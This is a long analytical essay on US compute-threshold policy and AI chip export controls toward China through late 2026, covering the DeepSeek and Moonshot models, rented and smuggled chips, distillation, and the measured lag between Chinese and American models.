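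The order had two more thresholds. One covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. The other covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could in theory finish a 10²⁶ run in under twelve days. Unlike the chip rules, the order did not adjust for bit length, so the cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s counted in 16-bit operations but only 50,000 in 8-bit operations. The drafters meant all these figures to be provisional and told the Commerce Department to replace them with better ones. BIS proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

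Biden's national security memorandum on AI followed on 24 October 2024, the day Sullivan spoke about it at the War College. It described AI development as heavily dependent on computing resources and directed agencies to help get AI data centres built. An order of January 2025 went further by offering federal land. But the memorandum defined a frontier model by its performance on public tests of reasoning and science, not by the number of operations used to train it. The White House therefore had two definitions of the most advanced AI in force at once. The earlier executive order needed a number that a company could check before training, when there was no model to test. The memorandum dealt with using and testing finished models, for which performance is the better guide.

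### The dispute over 10²⁶

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones released about a year earlier. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, beat Falcon 180B from 2023, although by the rule of thumb it took about a fifth as much compute to train as Falcon did.

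She also pointed to ways of improving a model that add little to its training compute. Developers can select better data, train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), give a model tools, or let it work longer on each answer. Letting models work longer has become much more important since she wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American one from a few months earlier. Its base model had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold.

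Hooker also complained that governments had published little to justify their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and no experiment shows that danger begins at either level. She proposed adjusting the thresholds as the field changes, for instance by covering a fixed share of each year's most compute-intensive models, and combining them with other measures of risk.

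The usual reply, set out in Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that a compute threshold is only a first filter. A regulator wants to spare the thousands of small projects very unlikely to be dangerous and look closely at the few that might be. Compute is inexpensive to measure, the developer knows it in advance, and outsiders can check it roughly. The developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the finished model, and Heim and Koessler agreed that compute alone should not determine them.

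This reply is a fairly good defence of the 2023 order, which required developers to report but did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. If the filter caught a harmless model, the developer only had to do some paperwork. The lower biological threshold also suggests that the drafters knew a small specialised model could be dangerous. But the reply is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model. If a model like R1 had proved dangerous, the government would have had no warning from the threshold.

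Falling prices cause a separate problem. If chips keep getting cheaper at the pace Epoch AI estimates, a training run that cost $140 million in 2023 will cost about $19 million five years later, and a threshold meant for the largest developers will cover companies far from the frontier. Grok 4's training run was already five times over the threshold. Raising the threshold keeps the number of covered models small, but it exempts models that were worrying enough to report a few years earlier and are no less capable now. Hooker's moving threshold has the same weakness, because the damage a model can do to a hospital's computers does not depend on how it ranks against this year's releases.

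The defence fails altogether once a government uses the number to decide what people may do, and in January 2025 the administration did that.

### A quota for most of the world

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion rule. It was the most ambitious use of the compute-centric theory so far. Earlier rules had listed the places that could not have advanced chips. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), this one required a licence to export the chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

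The exceptions sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. Everyone else, more than 120 countries from Poland and Israel to India and Brazil, came under a cap of about 790 million TPP per country from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

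Because the cap was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips if they were more powerful. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same quota would have covered around 22,000 of them. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. Companies that met security standards could exceed it, but the large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the top tier as a whole, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

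Fifty thousand H100s in one place, running at 40% of top speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them almost ten months. The cap would therefore have let a middle-tier country build a model that was near the frontier in early 2025, but the country would then have fallen steadily behind if the largest runs kept growing at their recent pace. Under the theory, such a country would come to rely on American models or on American companies' data centres. That prospect was much of the cap's appeal to officials who held the theory, and it gave the countries concerned good reason to object.

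The rule also controlled model weights, the file of parameters produced by training. Anyone exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps them private) needed a licence if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. Controlling weights was odd for a policy that had started from the insight that chips are much easier to control than files. The most likely explanation is that a chip ban loses much of its value if the other side can get the models trained on those chips. The control would have obliged careful companies to guard their weights, but it would have done little to prevent theft.

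Here the 10²⁶ threshold itself triggered legal restrictions, rather than serving as a first filter. A company whose model crossed it needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to its own data centre in a middle-tier country, however harmless the model proved in tests. Hooker's objections apply fully to this use of the threshold.

### What is left in December 2026

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal duty to report. That May, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

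The announcement made it unclear whether some older restrictions still applied, which seems to have been unintended. The Diffusion rule had absorbed these restrictions, including licence requirements for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, and its own status was now unsettled. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department took about a year to issue guidance that it would enforce them. It is unclear how many chips went to these branches in the meantime.

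Policy on direct sales to China changed more often. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory more than 40% faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. The rule also limited shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker had shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

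The old limit of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence. But the H200 scores more than three times that and is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits. In effect, Trump brought back the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in September 2022, with China one generation behind instead of two. The new ceiling does include memory speed, unlike the Biden administration's tests for processors.

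In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then Beijing was holding up the shipments. In August it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

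Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter before stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced on the 17 November earnings call that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the sales had been routed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, and that China had already been refusing most deliveries. The January rule remains in force, so the trade could restart if Washington, Beijing or Nvidia changes its position again.

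The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion rule, including its quotas, tiers and control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

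The main purpose of the rule is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. This had been legal until then. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a January 2009 BIS opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. For four years, the controls had restricted where chips could go without restricting who used them. For anyone who believes that compute drives AI progress, this was a large gap, because a model trained on a rented chip in Malaysia is as good as one trained on the same chip in Shanghai.

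An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. At 40% of top speed, that many H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in twelve days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶ operations, so the limit allows ordinary business but rules out training anything near the frontier. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could still rent smaller amounts in many unconnected places. That would help much more with inference, which is easy to split across sites, than with training.

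BIS states the aim of this rule more frankly than it did in 2022. The restrictions are meant to hinder Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. The Trump administration had thrown out Biden's order and his Diffusion rule, but it wrote the compute-centric theory into the regulations in plainer words than Biden's staff had used. BIS seems to have been a reluctant author. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, much as the White House had supplied the plan in 2022.

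Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the numbers and definitions may change again. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million figure and the method for adding up linked sites.

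## Has computing power decided who leads in AI?

By December 2026, American companies had several times as much computing power for AI as Chinese companies, but the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. A simple version of the compute-centric theory would predict a wider gap. The small gap first became hard to ignore in the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released two models.

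### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a language model that the company judged comparable to leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gave V3 94.1 points on a composite of several tests and gave 95.5 to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

DeepSeek also published enough detail for outsiders to work out how much computing the training took. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb then gives:

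6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

American developers had used far more computing power to train earlier models than DeepSeek used for V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on slightly more text than V3. Its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many as V3's, yet V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or six times V3's total.

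Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. Most of V3's parameters sit in small sub-networks, the "experts". For each token, the model scores the experts for relevance and uses only the few with the highest scores. Such models tend to send too many tokens to the same few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek's engineers therefore added a small adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the number for overused experts and raised it for underused ones.

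DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and had the chips exchange results while still calculating. Exchanging results this way was especially useful because they trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's official training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It wrote that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data, but many people took it as the full cost of building V3. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that private guesses put the real cost nearer $500 million. He also thought DeepSeek had reported far too few chips.

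On the second point, the published figures are at least consistent. To finish the main part of the run in the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports, each H800 had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 35% of the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers, an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster. The run is therefore believable, and the doubt concerns everything that came before it. The fair comparison is with the final run of an American model. At the same rent and efficiency, the final run of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $60 million.

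### Did the controls fail?

Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, had supported the chip controls in 2022. He told McGuire that DeepSeek seemed to be a blow to the controls, because China had produced very good AI despite them.

McGuire replied that DeepSeek had not surprised him, because a developer could still make a fairly good model with relatively few chips, and a state-backed campaign could afford even $500 million. He said the controls were supposed to work gradually, like "boiling the frog", because the cost of keeping up would rise as frontier models needed more chips.

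The arithmetic supports his point about cost. At the speed they reached when training V3, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need more than 22 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. V3 is also a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek could legally buy the H800s it used until October 2023. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China, so the cluster that trained V3 was about a quarter of one percent of them. V3 shows that the first version of the rules left Chinese developers with enough good chips, and the Biden administration had already conceded this by rewriting the rules.

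DeepSeek itself has complained of a shortage of computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. The report is better evidence than Liang's remark, because a founder may find it convenient to blame the ban, while engineers have little reason to misstate the cause of a weakness in their own model. SemiAnalysis also reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

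McGuire went further and said that export controls were the reason China lacked the biggest data centres. In written testimony to a House committee, the researcher Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and limited capital, especially for start-ups. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan's account seems more likely. Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought more chips, but few could have matched American spending.

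### Better algorithms

V3's performance seems to owe more to ideas than to hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the standard measurement of such progress, compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. It still attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement over the period to larger training runs.

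V3's efficiency was impressive, but it fits that trend fairly well. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and if the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about sixfold in that time. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and was somewhat better. The novelty was that a Chinese company had achieved this efficiency and published its methods.

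DeepSeek published its methods, which also limits how much they can help China's position in AI. An American company can use the same methods on many more chips. To catch up through algorithms alone, Chinese developers would need better algorithms than their rivals and would have to keep them secret.

Later work has raised the question of whether a developer with few chips can get the full benefit of a new algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to see how much compute each had saved. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the rest would add less than another tenfold.

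Most of the missing gain came from one change, replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer saves little computing power when training a small model but a great deal when training a large one. Extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for nearly 7,000 of the 22,000.

Small experiments suggest that many gains people credit to algorithms would have been small without large amounts of compute. If so, the case for compute as the driver of past progress is stronger. But this finding depends on extrapolating from those experiments to enormous models, and not every innovation tested behaved like the transformer. DeepSeek's V3 also shows that a company can benefit greatly from good engineering at a scale well below the frontier. The experiments needed to find such methods take chips too, however, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million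 cost figure for V3 excludes them.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also saves compute. Suppose a model solves a kind of hard problem once in a hundred attempts. Its developer needs about a hundred attempts to get one correct solution for it to learn from. If a stronger model solves the same kind of problem half the time, the developer can get a correct solution from it in about two attempts. The company that built the stronger model has already paid to train it.

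DeepSeek distilled its own models this way when it used solutions from its reasoning model R1 to improve V3. American companies object when Chinese developers distill American models, because their terms of service forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

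If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of V3's training text and too little to build a whole model. But worked solutions to hard problems improve a model much more per token than ordinary web pages do, and developers use them in the last stages of training, which produce much of a model's skill at programming and mathematics.

OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation far more aggressively in September 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. Chinese researchers say the companies now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and give weaker answers to accounts they suspect. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they could no longer distill these models at all.

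Their estimate is useful because they made it in internal discussions, where they had no reason to impress the public. It implies that distillation has gained Chinese developers several months. Anthropic, which sells the models in question and wants tighter limits on both chips and distillation, makes a similar argument in public. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats limits on both as necessary for a commanding American lead.

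Distillation weakens the claim that a government can keep the benefits of compute from a rival by controlling chips, because a Chinese company that distils an American model gets some of the value of chips it was never allowed to buy. It is still consistent with the claim that compute drives progress, since somebody had to use compute to train the stronger model.

### More compute per answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 get better results without a larger training run, but they use extra compute each time somebody uses them, and the company running the model pays for it.

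The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the model generated 150 million tokens to complete the tester's Intelligence Index, a set of ten evaluations. The median for comparable models was 87 million, so some of the model's high score may come from writing more. A developer that is short of chips can generate this many tokens on a test, but will find it harder to do so for millions of paying customers.

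### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also used far more American hardware than the controls were meant to allow, some of it smuggled into China. Nobody has a good count of the smuggled chips, so CSIS left them out of its totals. Mallaby said on the podcast that only about three people in the US government were checking shipments to China for violations.

Parekh reports that more Chinese companies turned to renting chips in data centres abroad after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. McGuire said in 2026 that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without anyone breaking the law. Mallaby asked whether this totally negated the policy, and McGuire said he thought it did, given how capable AI had become. He said one argument for allowing such rentals is that an American company can cut off a customer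 but cannot take back a chip it has sold. Mallaby doubted that cutting off access would work if the customer used a front company.

It is hard to tell how much they rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) argues that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but that cloud companies do not disclose how much Chinese customers use. The best available figure comes from a *South China Morning Post* report, summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The report puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

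If that is even roughly right, rented chips provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can make in a year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its flagship is about half as powerful as an H100, so that output would equal about 750,000 H100s, or three-quarters of the rented total.

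Moonshot depended on rented chips more than most. Parekh writes that it got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these were vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. After the new restrictions on remote access took effect in November, Alibaba warned that they could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

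The best-known Chinese models are weak evidence that a country can do without advanced chips, because their developers had such chips, many of them American.

### How large is the gap in chips?

The most detailed estimate of a single site's computing capacity is for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on and around its buildings in satellite images. From the heat these units could remove, they estimated how much power the computers could draw and how many Huawei chips that power would run. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

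Their method gives a wide 90% range, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They searched for larger sites in China and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since. By this measure, Horinger is a little over two years behind.

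China's share is larger in national totals. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, though the American chips were faster on average. More than half of the Chinese total consisted of chips that Nvidia had modified for sale there. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China.

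China is weakest in new chip production. Somala and Bye calculate that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, and so add about 4% as much computing power. McGuire had reached the same figure in an earlier article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Comparison | China's figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips in the country, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 32% |
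| Total computing capacity, November 2026 (Hoover Institution) | 14% |
| Horinger and Colossus 2, November 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | 7% |
| Output of Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 (Somala and Bye) | 4% |

Writers who want to show that China is hopelessly behind tend to quote the last row, which is accurate but leaves out every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies bought earlier, smuggled in or rented. The 14% figure is probably the best guide to what the whole country can use, though it may not include chips rented abroad.

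### How large is the gap in models?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each major open model, it counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index and when the open model's weights became public. Most of the leading Chinese models are open, so the figures are a fair guide to China's position.

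| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. On the separate Intelligence Index, Moonshot seemed to have almost caught up when the model launched in October with a score of 55. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

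The average gap is a safer measure than a comparison of individual models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Wang puts the Chinese lag at six to nine months. Raschka's comparison omits Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November, because the company kept its weights private. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claims the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is the company's own assessment.

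The true lag is probably longer than public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier online analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary of his views by 4o4-ai. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

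### Why so many chips buy only a few months

Lambert was surprised that the gap in models had not grown, given how much more compute the American companies had. This is somewhat less surprising once one calculates how much of a time lead a compute advantage provides.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made each operation worth about 2.8 times as much each year. Together, these have increased effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) about fourteenfold a year. If China has the same algorithms as the United States and, as Wang estimates, a seventh of the compute, it is about nine months behind, because at that growth rate American developers had a seventh of their current effective compute about nine months ago.

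This calculation is crude because it assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips for training and that algorithms are still improving at the old rate. But it suggests that the compute-centric theory should predict a lag of about six to nine months from a sevenfold gap. Because the field moves so fast, a country with far fewer chips can be only months behind in models. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same gap would mean a lag of about 21 months.

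The lag of three or four months that Raschka and Epoch AI measure is harder to explain by compute alone, because by the same arithmetic it corresponds to a compute gap of only about twofold. Distillation, preparation for public tests, and rented chips that the national totals miss probably account for much of the difference.

China also needs only one leading laboratory to be near the frontier, and CSIS argues that it could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Horinger supports this argument, since at 40% of top speed it could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. Colossus 2 could do it in about 13 days, so American companies can try many more things and serve far more customers in the time a Chinese company needs for one large run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more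 generally that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect a country's whole AI industry. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert similarly attributes the long-run gap more to economics than to ability, because revenue from AI pays for further investment.

Amazon's Ergo is evidence against the view that chips are enough. Amazon has some of the largest data centres in the world and is not constrained by export controls, yet Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could. Still, the ranking of these two models plainly reflects something other than access to chips, such as the researchers' skill or the company's priorities.

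Judged by the lag at release, McGuire's prediction that the controls would hurt more over time has not yet come true. The lag fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even as frontier training runs grew. This may be because, by the arithmetic above, the lag lengthens only if the ratio between the two sides' compute widens, however large the training runs become. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could keep that ratio from widening much by renting the chips they could not buy or make.

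That may change if the gap in computing power widens. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the record for the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, the largest will by then be about 40 times the size of Huawei's site, up from 14 times now. Huawei would struggle to close that gap even with smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

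The restrictions on rented chips and the crackdown on distillation will test the theory better than anything has so far. If compute matters as much as Biden's staff believed, Chinese models should fall further behind, towards the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers feared and then beyond. If they are still three or four months behind at the end of 2027, after a year with far fewer American chips and far fewer answers from American models to learn from, it will be hard to argue that control over compute decides who leads.

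## Do chip controls make sense only if powerful AI comes soon?

Chip controls can hold China back only until it makes comparable chips itself. If powerful AI arrives before then, America's lead may be decisive. If it arrives later, China will have its own chips, and the United States will have lost sales and sped up the growth of a rival chip industry. By this reasoning, someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 should oppose the controls.

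Nathan Labenz raised a version of this question with Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. He expected the controls to limit Chinese AI at least until the dates by which *AI 2027* and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast AGI. He was less sure about their effect if AGI did not arrive by 2030. He said he had seen China build a hospital in eight days, and that it might well build a chip industry in five years.

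Sullivan replied that withholding the chips was "common sense". China had caught up with America in several military technologies, but America had not given China its jet engines or hypersonic missiles, and he saw no reason to treat the best chips differently. He wanted America to reach powerful AI first and thought denying China computing power would help.

He did not say what would happen if 2030 passed without AGI. His comparison with missiles implies that a country should withhold such technology from a rival even if the rival will eventually build it. But refusing to sell missiles to an adversary costs almost nothing, whereas Nvidia had a large civilian market in China.

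### How likely does powerful AI have to be?

Suppose the controls bring a benefit B if powerful AI comes before China can replace the chips, and a loss L if it does not. If p is the probability that it comes in time, the controls pay on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

p > L ÷ (B + L)

The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

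| Benefit if AI comes in time (B) | Loss if it does not (L) | Controls pay if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

An official could think powerful AI very unlikely to come in time and still favour the controls if the benefit is 10 and the loss is 1. If China needs five years to replace the chips, a 2% chance of powerful AI in each year adds up to almost 10%, which is just enough to justify the controls. They can therefore make sense to someone who doesn't expect powerful AI soon, as long as there is a modest chance of it and the benefit is this much larger than the loss.

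B is the difference the controls make, which is smaller than the value of winning. If America would have stayed ahead anyway, or if China keeps up despite the controls, B is close to zero. Suppose the controls would change the outcome in only one case out of five. If winning is worth 10, B is then 2, and the required probability rises from 9% to 33%.

Powerful AI can also come too soon for the controls to help. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have its effect, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. If powerful AI had arrived in 2023, the October 2022 rules would have made little difference. The controls help most if powerful AI arrives after China's stock of foreign chips has become inadequate and before its own factories can make up the shortage.

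### "Very positive, no matter what"

Biden's former officials mostly reject the second half of the argument, that the United States is worse off if powerful AI comes late. McGuire said his colleagues saw the return on the controls as "very positive, no matter what". But he went on to describe only the case in which AI chips matter a lot, which few people dispute. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the policy was "long-overdue" and independent of AGI, and pointed to the use of chips in nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

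This argument adds to the formula a benefit that the controls would bring even if powerful AI did not come in time. If that benefit is worth 0.5 and the loss is 1, the net loss is 0.5 and the required probability falls from 9% to about 5%. If the benefit is at least as large as the loss, the controls are justified at any probability, and the case for them no longer depends on when powerful AI comes.

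The nuclear uses add little to the case for chip controls, since by Chhabra's own account they take few chips. Hacking is a better example of how AI can matter for security without matching human intelligence. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had a demonstration in which AI could probably repeat the data breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau, for well under fifty cents. Doing the same around the world might cost less than $10,000. Such attacks are hard to prevent with chip controls, though, because they take very little computing power, and Chinese developers have had models of similar quality within months.

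Controls should matter more where a country needs a lot of AI at once, for example to run an army's logistics or do office work across an economy. Labenz had noticed the case for controls moving in this direction. They were first supposed to deny China advanced military applications, then frontier models, and by 2025 the researcher Lennart Heim was hoping America could run ten times as many AI workers as China. Labenz asked whether this amounted to denying ordinary Chinese people an AI doctor. Sullivan said this was "absolutely not" the aim, and that he did not know where AI workers came into it.

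This is awkward for the officials, because the benefit they least want to claim, a general shortage of computing power in China, is probably the one that depends least on when AGI arrives.

### Did the controls hasten China's chip industry?

Chhabra could think of no industry in which America had kept China dependent by continuing to sell. He said that when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, Beijing concluded that dependence on America was a bad bet. He summed up China's approach as "buy it until you can make it", after which China pushes out the foreign supplier and competes for that supplier's customers abroad.

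He and his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, also doubted that Nvidia's software, CUDA, would keep Chinese customers from switching to other chips. Switching is a nuisance because programmers have written AI code for CUDA for years. But Google trains models on its own chips and Anthropic uses Amazon's, and both had only commercial reasons to switch. A Chinese company could presumably switch too if its government ordered it to.

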